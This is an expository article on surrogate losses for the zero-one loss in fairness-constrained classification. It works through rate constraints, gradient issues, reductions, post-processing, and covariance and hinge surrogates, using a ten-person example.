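# Surrogate losses for the zero-one loss in fairness-constrained training

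## Fair classification as a problem about counted decisions

A binary classifier gives one of two answers about each case, such as whether to grant or refuse a loan. In fairness-constrained training, developers make the classifier as accurate as they can while limiting how far its answers may differ between groups, such as men and women. The limit usually applies to counts. For instance, two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most five percentage points. Most classifiers are trained with gradient methods, which cannot use these counts directly because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore replace each counted decision with a smoother function of the classifier's output, called a surrogate. A model can satisfy a limit on the surrogate and still break the limit on real decisions, and much of the research concerns when this happens and how to prevent it.

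### Scores, decisions and errors

For each case x, the classifier computes a real number f(x), called the score. It accepts the case when the score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The threshold can be set at zero without loss of generality, because a lender with a cut-off of 620 can subtract 620 from every score and make the same decisions. The indicator I(x) equals 1 when f(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, so its average over any set of people is the share that the classifier accepts.

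Each training case also has a label y, which is +1 if acceptance would have been right (the applicant repaid) and −1 if it would have been wrong. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. This loss uses the same indicator I(x), since it equals 1 − I(x) when y = +1 and I(x) when y = −1. Accuracy and fairness are therefore both averages of the same step function over different sets of people.

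Ten people are split into two groups of five. Group A has scores 8, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and group B has 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −2. The classifier accepts people with positive scores, one in A and four in B, so the acceptance rates are 20% and 80%. The true gap is the difference between the groups in a rate computed from actual decisions, which here is 0.60 (B minus A). It depends only on the signs of the scores, so it would still be 0.60 if the 8 were 0.1 or 800. Changing one decision moves a group's rate by 0.20, so the gap can only change in steps of that size. Accepting one more person in A reduces it to 0.40, and accepting two more reduces it to 0.20.

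### Which rates should be equal

The literature has no single answer to this. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, survey many definitions and argue that the right one depends on the setting: whether a reliable ground truth exists, how much the outcome's frequency differs between groups, how harmful mistakes are, and whether there is a regulation to enforce. Four definitions come up often in work on surrogates.

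Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the groups have equal acceptance rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it, both of which go back to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. The paper proposes two alternatives that take the label into account, and a perfect predictor satisfies both. Under equal opportunity, people whose label is +1 have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people whose label is −1, so that both the true positive rate and the false positive rate match across groups.

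*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) adds equal accuracy, which requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group. In the table, "mean over B" is the average over the members of group B. C(x) is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, so it equals I(x) when y = +1 and 1 − I(x) when y = −1.

| Definition | Gap between groups B and A |
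|---|---|
| Demographic parity | mean over B of I(x) − mean over A of I(x) |
| Equal opportunity | the same difference, over people with y = +1 only |
| Equalized odds | two differences, one over people with y = +1 and one over people with y = −1 |
| Equal accuracy | mean over B of C(x) − mean over A of C(x) |

All of these are what Cotter and colleagues call rate constraints. A rate constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of acceptance and rejection rates on chosen subsets of the data, with non-negative weights. A difference in acceptance rates fits this form because A's rejection rate is one minus its acceptance rate. Requiring "B's acceptance rate minus A's is at most ε" is therefore the same as requiring "B's acceptance rate plus A's rejection rate is at most 1 + ε". For the ten people, that sum is 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, which exceeds the limit of 1.10 for ε = 0.10.

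Papers differ in which acceptance rates they compare. Cotter et al. compare each group's rate with that of the whole population rather than with the other group's. Among the ten people, the overall acceptance rate is 0.50, so each group differs from it by 0.30, half the gap between A and B. Two papers can therefore use the same ε to mean different things.

The four definitions also need different data. Demographic parity ignores the labels, so a developer can impose it on a large unlabelled dataset. The other three depend on the labels, so they are only as convincing as the labels. If the labels come from past decisions or arrests, equal opportunity means equal treatment of the people who were labelled deserving on that basis.

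### The ratio form and the four-fifths rule

US employment guidelines compare selection rates by dividing them. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If A has the lower acceptance rate, the condition is

A's rate ÷ B's rate ≥ 0.8, or equivalently 0.8 × B's rate − A's rate ≤ 0.

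The second version has no division and is again a weighted sum of averaged indicators. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace 0.8 with a general factor δ and impose the constraint in both directions, so that neither group's rate can be too far below the other's. For the ten people, the ratio is 0.25 and the left-hand side of the second version is 0.44, above the rule's maximum of zero.

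Meeting this condition does not by itself make a model comply with the law. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the ratio was only a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. The ratio also does not account for sample size. They imagine two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten, that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have been 0.67 against men. Courts tend to rely on tests of statistical significance instead.

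The rule may also soon lose some of its official standing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies that issued the 1978 guidelines containing the rule, plans to rescind its part of them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected a final action in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and said that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

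### The datasets

Most experiments on surrogates use a few public datasets. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, and Khatti and colleagues give the size of Law School.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | men and women | 48,842 people, about 2 to 1 |
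| COMPAS | whether a criminal defendant reoffends within two years | African-American and Caucasian defendants | 5,278 people, about 3 to 2 |
| Bank Marketing | whether a client takes out a term deposit | clients aged 25 to 60 and all others | 41,188 people, about 20 to 1 |
| Law School | whether a law student passes the bar exam | racial groups | 20,798 people |
| CelebA | an attribute of a photographed celebrity's face, such as smiling | usually men and women | about 200,000 photographs |

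Papers do not always use a dataset whole. Khatti and colleagues, for example, work with 32,561 of the people in Adult.

Their statistics for Adult and Law School show that limiting the difference between groups' positive rates can have a very different effect from limiting the ratio. In the Adult training data, 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women have the positive label. In Law School, 92.3% of one racial group and 72.3% of the other do. A classifier that reproduced every label would have a demographic parity gap of almost exactly 0.20 on both datasets, but its ratio would be 0.36 on Adult and 0.78 on Law School, just short of four-fifths. A cap of 0.20 on the difference would therefore allow a perfect classifier on both datasets, while the four-fifths condition would require a small change on Law School and a very large one on Adult.

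The same statistics provide a baseline for accuracy. A classifier that rejects everyone in Adult is right 75.6% of the time, and one that accepts everyone in Law School is right 89.1% of the time. Both satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, since they treat everybody alike. They fail equal accuracy because the constant answer is right for a different share of each group. A classifier with 90% accuracy on Law School and a gap near zero is therefore only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than accepting everyone.

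### The training problem

Write θ for the classifier's adjustable parameters. With demographic parity as the chosen definition, fair training is the problem

minimize over θ: the average loss on the training data
subject to: |B's acceptance rate − A's acceptance rate| ≤ ε.

The absolute value imposes an upper and a lower limit. Setting ε to zero would require exact equality, but Cotter and colleagues advise leaving some room between the two limits, which makes the problem easier to solve.

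A developer can also leave training unchanged and adjust the decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues take a finished score and give each group its own threshold, adding randomness where a fixed threshold cannot produce the right rates. In the ten-person example, a lender could keep B's decisions as they are and accept each of A's four people at −1 with probability three quarters, which would give both groups an expected rate of 80%. This needs no surrogate, but the lender must know and use each applicant's group when deciding, whereas a classifier trained under a fairness limit can do without that information after training.

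There are three standard ways of bringing the limit into training. The simplest is a penalty, which adds the gap to the objective:

average loss + ρ × |gap|.

The developer picks the weight ρ before training. With ρ = 0.5, the gap of 0.60 among the ten people adds 0.30 to the objective, so closing it lowers the objective only if the average loss rises by less than 0.30. The weight penalizes the gap but does not cap it. It is hard to predict what gap a given weight will produce, so developers usually train many times to find out. Khatti and colleagues found that on Law School a larger weight did not reliably reduce the gap, which they attributed to the optimization problem getting harder as the weight grows.

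A hard constraint requires that the gap not exceed ε, however much accuracy is lost. Its advantage is that ε can be interpreted on its own. Cotter and colleagues give the example of requiring a classifier to find 80% of the positive cases in India, which means the same thing whether it is the only requirement or one of a hundred. The weights of several penalties, by contrast, can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

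The Lagrangian is a common way of solving the constrained problem, and it looks like a penalty whose weights change during training. It adds one term for each limit:

average loss + λ₁ × (B's rate − A's rate − ε) + λ₂ × (A's rate − B's rate − ε).

Training alternates between adjusting θ to make the whole expression smaller and adding to each multiplier, λ₁ and λ₂, an amount proportional to the bracket beside it, without letting either fall below zero. With ε = 0.10, the first bracket for the ten people is 0.50 and the second is −0.70. So λ₁ grows, λ₂ stays at zero, and the next change to θ puts more weight on closing the gap. Once the gap falls below 0.10, the first bracket turns negative and λ₁ starts to shrink. When the loss and the constraints are convex in θ, the two steps have a balance point that solves the original problem. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and Cotter and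 colleagues warn that training may swing between different solutions without settling.

### Two places for a surrogate

The indicator appears twice in the training problem, in the loss that the objective averages and in the rates that the constraint compares. It has no usable gradient in either place, so a developer needs a surrogate for each. The two surrogates can be different functions. Khatti and colleagues, for instance, use cross-entropy in the objective and a smoothed version of the step in the constraint. Updating the multipliers doesn't require a surrogate, because it takes only the size of the gap between the rates, so the proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter's group uses the true count for that update.

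Replacing the loss in the objective is routine, and nearly every classifier is trained that way whether or not anyone cares about fairness. The replacement in the constraint raises problems of its own. If φ is the surrogate, training sees the surrogate gap,

mean over B of φ(f(x)) − mean over A of φ(f(x)),

and the true gap equals this plus an approximation error, which Yao and colleagues name the surrogate-fairness gap. A limit of ε on the surrogate gap therefore guarantees only that the true gap is at most ε plus the size of the approximation error.

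A crude surrogate can still be safe in the objective. Many common surrogates lie above the zero-one loss at every score, so minimizing their average minimizes an upper bound on the error rate. This reasoning fails for a difference in acceptance rates between groups. A surrogate that lies above the acceptance indicator everywhere overstates both groups' rates, and because group A's rate is subtracted, overstating it lowers the estimated gap.

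## Why the zero-one loss gives no usable gradient

At each step, a gradient method computes how the objective would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. For a rate computed by counting, such as the zero-one loss, this response is almost always zero, because a slight change in the weights shifts everyone's score a little but usually moves nobody across the threshold.

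### The chain rule for an averaged indicator

Write the indicator as I(x) = H(f(x)), where H is the step function. By the chain rule, the derivative of a group's acceptance rate with respect to the weights θ is

average over the group of H′(f(x)) × ∂f(x)/∂θ.

The second factor, how each person's score changes with the weights, causes no trouble. The first factor, the slope of the step, is zero at every nonzero score and undefined at a score of zero. Cotter and colleagues describe indicators as "not even semi-differentiable", because the slope is infinite on one side of the jump. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, therefore returns a gradient of zero for the whole rate.

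Suppose a developer adds ρ × |gap| to a cross-entropy loss and computes the gap from the model's actual decisions. The penalty raises the value of the objective, but the gradient is still that of cross-entropy alone. From the same starting point, training produces the same model whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 500. A Lagrangian has the same problem. If the ten people's gap stayed at 0.60 for 1,000 updates, with a limit of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier λ₁ would reach 5, but the gradient it multiplies would still be zero.

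The ten people also show what the rate looks like between jumps. Group A's scores are 8 and four times −1. Add the same offset b to all five:

| Offset b | A's acceptance rate | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 or below | 0% | 0.80 |
| above −8, up to 1 | 20% | 0.60 |
| above 1 | 100% | −0.20 |

At b = 0 the derivative is zero, even though an offset of 1.01 would get four more people accepted. That change would also make the gap jump past the range within 0.10 of zero. No offset puts the gap in that range, so changing the offset alone cannot satisfy the constraint.

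### The density at the threshold

In a large population, the acceptance rate can change smoothly. Suppose group A's scores have a probability density p. If we add an offset b to these scores, the classifier accepts everyone in the group whose original score was above −b. Raising b slightly adds the people just below that point, so at b = 0 the derivative of the acceptance rate is p(0), the density at the threshold.

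For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, the acceptance rate is 30.9% and the density at zero is 0.352. An offset of 0.1 should then raise the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 3.6.

Model weights usually move different people's scores by different amounts. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, derives the general formula for use in option pricing. In the notation of classifiers it is

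derivative of the rate = p(0) × average of ∂f(x)/∂θ over people whose score is zero.

So a useful gradient exists, and it depends only on people at the threshold. How a weight affects someone with a score of 8 is irrelevant, because a small change in the weight cannot reverse that person's acceptance. The gradient of each group's acceptance rate is the group's score density at the threshold times the weight's average effect on scores there, and the gradient of the gap is the difference between the two groups' gradients. For example, adding the same offset to every score changes the gap at the rate p_B(0) − p_A(0), which is zero if the two groups are equally dense at the threshold.

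### Why a finite sample hides it

For smooth functions, the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, and training relies on this whenever it estimates a gradient from a sample. The equality can fail when a function has a jump whose position depends on the parameter. *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives the example of a function that equals x if a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 is below x, and 0 otherwise. Its average is x², whose derivative is 2x. Differentiating draw by draw gives 1 for draws below x and 0 for the rest, which averages to x. The missing half comes from draws that switch from 0 to x as x grows. An acceptance rate changes only through such switches, so differentiating person by person misses the entire change.

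Option pricing has the same problem, since some options lose all their value when a share price touches a set barrier. Lakshtanov (2026), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs*, tests one with the share at 80.1, the barrier at 80 and very little time left. Differentiating each simulated price path gives a sensitivity to the share price of 0.35, but the correct value is about 3.24. Lakshtanov can compute the missing part because the simulation draws its random numbers from a known normal distribution, so a formula gives the density at the barrier. A developer training a classifier has only a list of scores from an unknown distribution.

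Collecting more data does not solve this. With 10,000 people drawn from the normal distribution above, neighbouring scores near the threshold are about 0.0003 apart. The acceptance rate then changes in very small steps, but it is still flat between them. Its overall slope appears only over an interval containing many people's scores.

An estimate of the density therefore needs a window around the threshold. The estimate is the number of people whose scores lie within the window, divided by the window's width and by the sample size. Comparing the acceptance rates after a small offset up and an equal offset down amounts to the same calculation. As Fries describes, a narrow window makes the estimate noisy and a wide one biases it. In the example, a window of width 0.01 contains about 35 of the 10,000 people, and the estimate is typically off by 17%. With a window of width 4, which contains more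 than 9,000 people, the estimate has very little noise but centres on 0.23 instead of 0.35. Small training batches make the choice of width harder, since in a batch of 100 even a window of width 0.1 contains only three or four people on average.

The usual fix is to smooth the step. In computer graphics, *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) models the hard edges of a printed calibration pattern as slightly blurred, so that there is no jump to differentiate. A sigmoid surrogate smooths the step in acceptance decisions, and its gradient is a density estimate with a soft-edged window. Three other approaches keep the true count and avoid differentiating it.

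### Exact optimization

Mixed-integer optimization treats each decision as an unknown in its own right. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, set out the method for linear models that predict a number, limiting the difference in how often the predictions for each group exceed chosen thresholds. With one threshold at zero, it applies to classification too. Each person gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and two conditions tie it to the score:

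f(x) ≤ M × z and f(x) ≥ −M × (1 − z),

where M is a number larger than any score. A positive score forces z to be 1 and a negative score forces it to be 0. The acceptance rate is then the average of the z's, and the fairness limit is an ordinary linear condition on them.

A solver searches by branch and bound. It first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the loss. It then creates two branches, with one variable fixed at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, solves both, and discards any branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has.

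This takes a long time because the first bound doesn't account for fairness. With M = 20 and every z set to one half, the two conditions require only that the ten people's scores lie between −10 and 10, which they all do. Both groups then appear to have an acceptance rate of 50%, so the gap appears to be zero when it is really 0.60. Deza and colleagues prove that no convex relaxation of the scores and z's alone can fix this, and they get a tighter bound by including each person's loss. The underlying problem remains NP-hard even with a single threshold and no loss to minimize, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data.

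The paper still uses surrogates in two places. The first is the objective, which is a smooth loss such as squared error or logistic loss. The second is the relaxation, which the paper also uses by itself to fit models because branch and bound can handle only moderately sized problems. The relaxation is then a surrogate because it replaces the counted decisions with fractional z's.

### Reduction to reweighted classification

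*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) starts from the Lagrangian. Once the multipliers are fixed, each person adds one fixed amount to the Lagrangian if accepted and another if rejected. Finding the best classifier for those multipliers is therefore ordinary classification with a different weight for each person.

For demographic parity, the multipliers change only the cost of acceptance. They raise it in the group with too many acceptances and lower it in the other. Among the ten people the groups are the same size, so the two changes are equal and opposite. With a change of 0.2, the costs are:

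| Group and label | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 | −0.2 | 1 | accept | 1.2 |
| A, −1 | 0.8 | 0 | reject | 0.8 |
| B, +1 | 0.2 | 1 | accept | 0.8 |
| B, −1 | 1.2 | 0 | reject | 1.2 |

Each person's weight is the difference between the two costs. A standard learning algorithm can use the answer with the lower cost as the person's label and the weight as their importance. If the change exceeds 1, some labels flip. With a change of 1.2, accepting a member of A with label −1 has a cost of −0.2 and rejecting them has a cost of 0, so the algorithm receives that person as a positive example.

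In each round of training, the learning algorithm fits a classifier using the current weights. The method then counts that classifier's decisions in each group and raises the multiplier for any limit the classifier breaks. The final model consists of all the classifiers, with one picked at random for each decision. If the learning algorithm solves each weighted problem exactly, this randomized classifier has close to the lowest training error that the fairness limit allows.

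The method's main drawback is that it has to refit the model many times. For demographic parity with two groups, the paper guarantees convergence within 16B² ln(5)/ν² rounds, where B caps the multipliers and ν is the tolerance. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1, that is about 257,000 rounds, and optimization error could still put the result 0.12 over the limit. In practice, the method takes much less computation. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that it took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient-boosting model underneath it.

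Randomization is also a drawback, since two identical applicants can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search over multipliers that returns a single classifier, though it may have lower accuracy or modestly violate the constraints. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity with two groups, but six for equalized odds with four groups, which they consider too much computation.

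The guarantee assumes a solver that minimizes the weighted zero-one loss exactly, and that loss has the same zero gradient as before. Cotter and colleagues criticize the method for sidestepping the indicators by assuming ideal solvers. The experiments in the original paper use logistic regression and boosted trees from a standard software library, which minimize a smooth surrogate instead. This surrogate is less dangerous than one in the constraint because the method still counts the real decisions of every classifier it trains. A poor solver can make the result less accurate or keep the method from converging, but the method still detects any violation on the training data.

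### Limits on the training weights alone

The reduction changes the weights in response to counted decisions. A simpler idea is to balance the weights between groups and hope that the resulting classifier is fair. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies this for boosting, which combines many simple classifiers and gives more weight at each round to cases that the earlier ones got wrong. Before each round, the method makes the smallest change to the weights that keeps the total weights on the two groups' positive examples within ε of each other.

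They warn that this limit is a "reweighting surrogate". It applies to a weighted average over training examples and does not bound the gap in the finished classifier's decisions. On COMPAS, with ε = 0.10, the classifier's equal-opportunity gap on test data was still 0.169, compared with 0.188 for ordinary boosting. With ε = 0.25, the results matched those of ordinary boosting, apparently because the weights already met the limit.

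The method did much better on Adult, where ε = 0.10 cut the gap from 0.185 to 0.029 but lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%. But training stopped after about five rounds on average instead of 100, so some of the improvement may come from a much simpler model.

The same experiments suggest how much the reduction depends on its solver. On Adult, the reduction reached a gap of zero and an accuracy of 76.1% in all ten random splits of the data, although its limit allowed a gap of 0.05. A classifier that rejects everyone would have roughly the same gap and accuracy.

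### Group thresholds set after training

Post-processing avoids the gradient problem because the scores are already fixed, leaving only one or two thresholds per group to choose. A computer can search for these by counting the outcomes at each candidate threshold.

Under equal opportunity, choosing a true positive rate determines the threshold in each group. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected cost of mistakes is a convex function of that rate, so a search that repeatedly narrows the range finds the best value. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match as well. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, and the two groups may have no worthwhile pair in common. Choosing randomly between two thresholds lets a group reach any pair on the line segment between the two thresholds' pairs, so the groups have more pairs in common.

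In the ten-person example, the lender needed randomness even for demographic parity because the groups are so small. With a single fixed threshold, group A's acceptance rate can only be 0%, 20% or 100%, and group B's can only be 0%, 80% or 100%. Without randomness, the lender could equalize the rates only by accepting everyone or no one.

Allowing a small gap between groups' error rates can remove the need for randomized decisions. Cruz and Hardt formulate the search for a classifier that satisfies equalized odds as a linear program with a chosen tolerance for this gap. In their worked example, exact equality requires randomized decisions for some groups, but a tolerance of 0.05 does not.

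Group thresholds require using an applicant's group to make the decision, which Deza and colleagues note the law often forbids in sensitive settings. New thresholds also cannot correct scores that order people badly within a group. Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss for equalized odds and equal opportunity. They compare the given score with the best possible predictor and take the largest difference in the share of people above any threshold, within any combination of group and label. The extra expected loss is at most 2√2 times that difference, so scores close to the best possible predictor give nearly optimal fair decisions. Agarwal and colleagues point out, however, that post-processing in general does not guarantee the most accurate fair classifier.

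The scores normally come from training with a surrogate loss, which affects accuracy, but the counts used to set the thresholds are still exact. The fairness calculation also uses a surrogate if the developer wants to train the model to account for the thresholds that will be applied later. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) does this by computing how the threshold that equalizes acceptance rates would move as the scores change. The gap in acceptance rates, when computed by counting, jumps as the scores change, so the method replaces its indicators with a smooth increasing function before differentiating.

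## Linear, covariance and hinge surrogates

The simplest surrogate replaces the zero-one step with the score f(x), so a limit on the gap in acceptance rates between groups becomes a limit on the gap in their average scores. In a linear model this gap is a linear function of the weights, so standard convex solvers can handle the limit. However, scores have no upper bound, so one very high score can offset many rejections. Hinge surrogates are flat over part of the score range, which reduces this problem but makes the limit harder to optimize.

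### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, arrived at the linear surrogate through a covariance. They give each person a number z, which is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and limit how strongly z varies with the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. For linear models they use the score as the distance. With N people and z̄ as the average of z, the constraint is

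−c ≤ (1/N) × sum over everyone of (z − z̄) × f(x) ≤ c.

Let z be 1 for the N₁ members of group B and 0 for the N₀ members of group A, so that z̄ = N₁/N. The factor z − z̄ is then N₀/N for each member of B and −N₁/N for each member of A, and the covariance splits in two:

covariance = (1/N) × [(N₀/N) × sum over B of f(x) − (N₁/N) × sum over A of f(x)].

The sum over B is N₁ times B's average score, and the sum over A is N₀ times A's. Both terms therefore contain N₀N₁, which gives

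covariance = (N₀N₁/N²) × (mean over B of f(x) − mean over A of f(x)).

The second bracket is the surrogate gap for φ(t) = t, or the linear gap for short. Limiting the covariance to c therefore limits the linear gap to c × N²/(N₀N₁).

The conversion factor depends on the group sizes. It is 0.25 for equal groups, 0.219 for men and women in the version of Adult that Zafar and colleagues use, and 0.046 for the two age groups in Bank Marketing. Setting c = 0.01 therefore allows average scores to differ by 0.046 on Adult and by 0.219 on Bank Marketing. These differences don't determine the acceptance rates. Zafar and colleagues write that they observed the link between covariance and acceptance rates only empirically, and that a precise mapping would depend on the classifier and the dataset.

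In the example of ten people, the linear gap and the covariance are both zero, although the classifier accepts 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Group A's scores are 8, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and group B's are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −2. Both groups average 0.8 because A's single score of 8 offsets its four negative scores. The classifier therefore satisfies any limit on the linear gap or the covariance.

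The constraint can also exclude fair classifiers, because equal acceptance rates do not imply a covariance near zero, even in a large sample. If half of one group scores 1, half of the other scores 3, and everyone else scores −1, both acceptance rates are 50%, but the average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero. Zafar and colleagues wrongly state that equal acceptance rates do imply a covariance near zero in a large enough sample. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) repeat this in the longer journal version, also titled *Fairness Constraints*, and add that the converse is false. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, draw one small dataset for each kind of failure. The linear gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.25 in the first, while the linear gap is 0.5 and the true gap is 0 in the second.

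If two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, equal average scores imply equal acceptance rates, because equalizing the averages makes the distributions identical. Data drawn from Gaussian distributions can come close to this. Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 synthetic data points from two Gaussians, one for each label, and made group membership depend on each point's position. Unconstrained logistic regression accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other, with an accuracy of 87%. Tightening the covariance limit brought the rates to 50% and 51% and lowered accuracy to 74%. When they tied group membership more closely to the label, the unconstrained rates were 21% and 87%, and the constraint brought them to 47% and 46%, with an accuracy of 60%.

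### Equal average scores among people with positive labels

Donini, Oneto and colleagues, in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, use the linear surrogate for equal opportunity. Their constraint compares only people with label +1:

|mean over B with y = +1 of f(x) − mean over A with y = +1 of f(x)| ≤ ε.

For a linear model without an intercept, f(x) is the dot product of the weights w and the features x. The difference in average scores is then w · u, where u is the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors. Setting ε to zero requires w to be perpendicular to u.

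A developer can build this constraint into the data before training. The method picks the feature i on which the groups' averages differ most, drops it, and replaces every other feature xⱼ with xⱼ − xᵢ × uⱼ/uᵢ, where uⱼ is the difference between the groups' averages on feature j. Suppose there are two features, and the averages differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. The only remaining feature is the second minus half the first, on which the averages differ by 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. Any linear model trained on the new data has a linear gap of zero, so a developer can use ordinary software without a constraint. Donini and colleagues tested this on a heart-rhythm dataset with the Lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The true gap fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

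They also bound the true gap. With sign(f(x)) equal to +1 for an accepted person and −1 for a rejected one, the acceptance indicator is (1 + sign(f(x)))/2. Their surrogate for it is (1 + f(x))/2, which makes the surrogate gap half the linear gap. The true gap is then at most half the linear gap plus

Δ̂ = ½ × (|mean over A of (sign(f(x)) − f(x))| + |mean over B of (sign(f(x)) − f(x))|),

where both means cover only people with positive labels. If all ten people in the example had positive labels, the first mean would be −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 and the second 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Δ̂ would be 0.8, a correct but weak bound on a gap of 0.60.

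On real data, Donini and colleagues measured much smaller values of Δ̂: 0.06 on Adult, 0.04 on COMPAS and between 0.03 and 0.05 on three other datasets. This suggests their classifiers' scores rarely behaved like those of the ten people. But Δ̂ is a property of the finished classifier, and the training method does nothing to keep it small. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) object in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a developer who can calculate Δ̂ can also get the true gap directly by counting the decisions.

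### The threshold and the scale of the scores

Adding the same amount to every score raises both groups' averages equally, so the linear gap does not change. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for both versions of the constraint. The true gap, however, can change a lot. Adding 1.01 to all ten scores gets everyone in A accepted but leaves one person in B rejected, which changes the true gap from 0.60 to −0.20. Adding 2.01 gets everyone accepted, so the true gap is zero. The linear gap is zero in all three cases. The constraint therefore does not restrict the intercept, and the loss alone determines where the threshold falls.

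A derivation by Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, shows how little a linear limit guarantees. Suppose that all scores lie between −M and M. The acceptance indicator is then at most 1 + f(x)/M, and minus the indicator is at most −f(x)/M. Using the first bound for B and the second for A gives

true gap ≤ 1 + (linear gap)/M.

A linear gap of zero thus guarantees only that the true gap is at most 1, which holds for every classifier. The average scores alone can't give a better guarantee. For example, if everyone in B scores 0.001 and everyone in A scores −0.001, the linear gap is 0.002 and the true gap is 1. Olfat and Aswani call the relaxation "fairly weak" and treat its limit as a tuning parameter.

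The same example shows that a model can meet a linear limit by making all its scores small. If A's score of 8 is changed to 0.5, A's average falls to −0.7, the linear gap is 1.5 and the true gap is still 0.60. Dividing every weight and the intercept by 100 then divides each score by 100 but keeps its sign, so all ten decisions stay the same. The linear gap falls to 0.015, which satisfies a limit of 0.02. Any linear classifier can meet any positive limit in this way, however unfair its decisions are.

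The training loss discourages this shrinking. Cross-entropy is about 0.69 per person when all scores are near zero, so shrinking raises the loss of a model that could predict well. Training will still shrink the weights as long as this raises the loss less than changing the decisions would, and regularization, which penalizes large weights, offsets part of the increase. Computing Donini's Δ̂ after training would reveal the problem, because in the shrunken example it is close to 0.60, the same as the true gap.

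Dividing the score by the length of the weight vector would give the geometric distance and stop the shrinking, but the constraint would no longer be convex. A limit of exactly zero also removes the benefit of shrinking, because a nonzero linear gap stays nonzero unless all the weights are set to zero, which gives everyone the same score. A zero limit does not help with the original ten people, whose linear gap is already zero.

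To strengthen the constraint, Olfat and Aswani also limit the difference between the variances of the groups' scores. The ten people's scores would violate this limit, because A's have a variance of 12.96 and B's have a variance of 1.96. The variance limit is not convex, so their algorithm solves a series of convex approximations and may stop at a local optimum. On a wine dataset and a German credit dataset, their method reduced the largest gap over all thresholds further than the linear constraint did, with little loss in how well the scores ranked cases. It constrains only the means and variances of the scores, so it does not guarantee equal acceptance rates either.

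### Flattening part of the line

For limits on error rates, Zafar and colleagues replace the score with min(0, y × f(x)), which is zero for a correct decision and equals the margin, a negative number, for a wrong one. For acceptance rates, the version is min(0, t), where t is the score. It is zero for everyone accepted, so A's 8 counts no more than a score of 0.1. The hinge max(t + 1, 0), which Wu and colleagues use, is instead zero for scores of −1 or less and rises with slope 1 above that.

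| Function of the score t | Average in A | Average in B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (true rate) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Linear, t | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hinge, max(t + 1, 0) | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| min(0, t) | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Both flattened functions do better than the line here, but each is unbounded on one side. Raising A's score of 8 to 9 makes the hinge gap zero, and lowering B's score of −2 to −4 makes the min(0, t) gap zero, though neither change affects any decision. The hinge is also flat below −1, so it provides no gradient for raising the scores of people who are firmly rejected.

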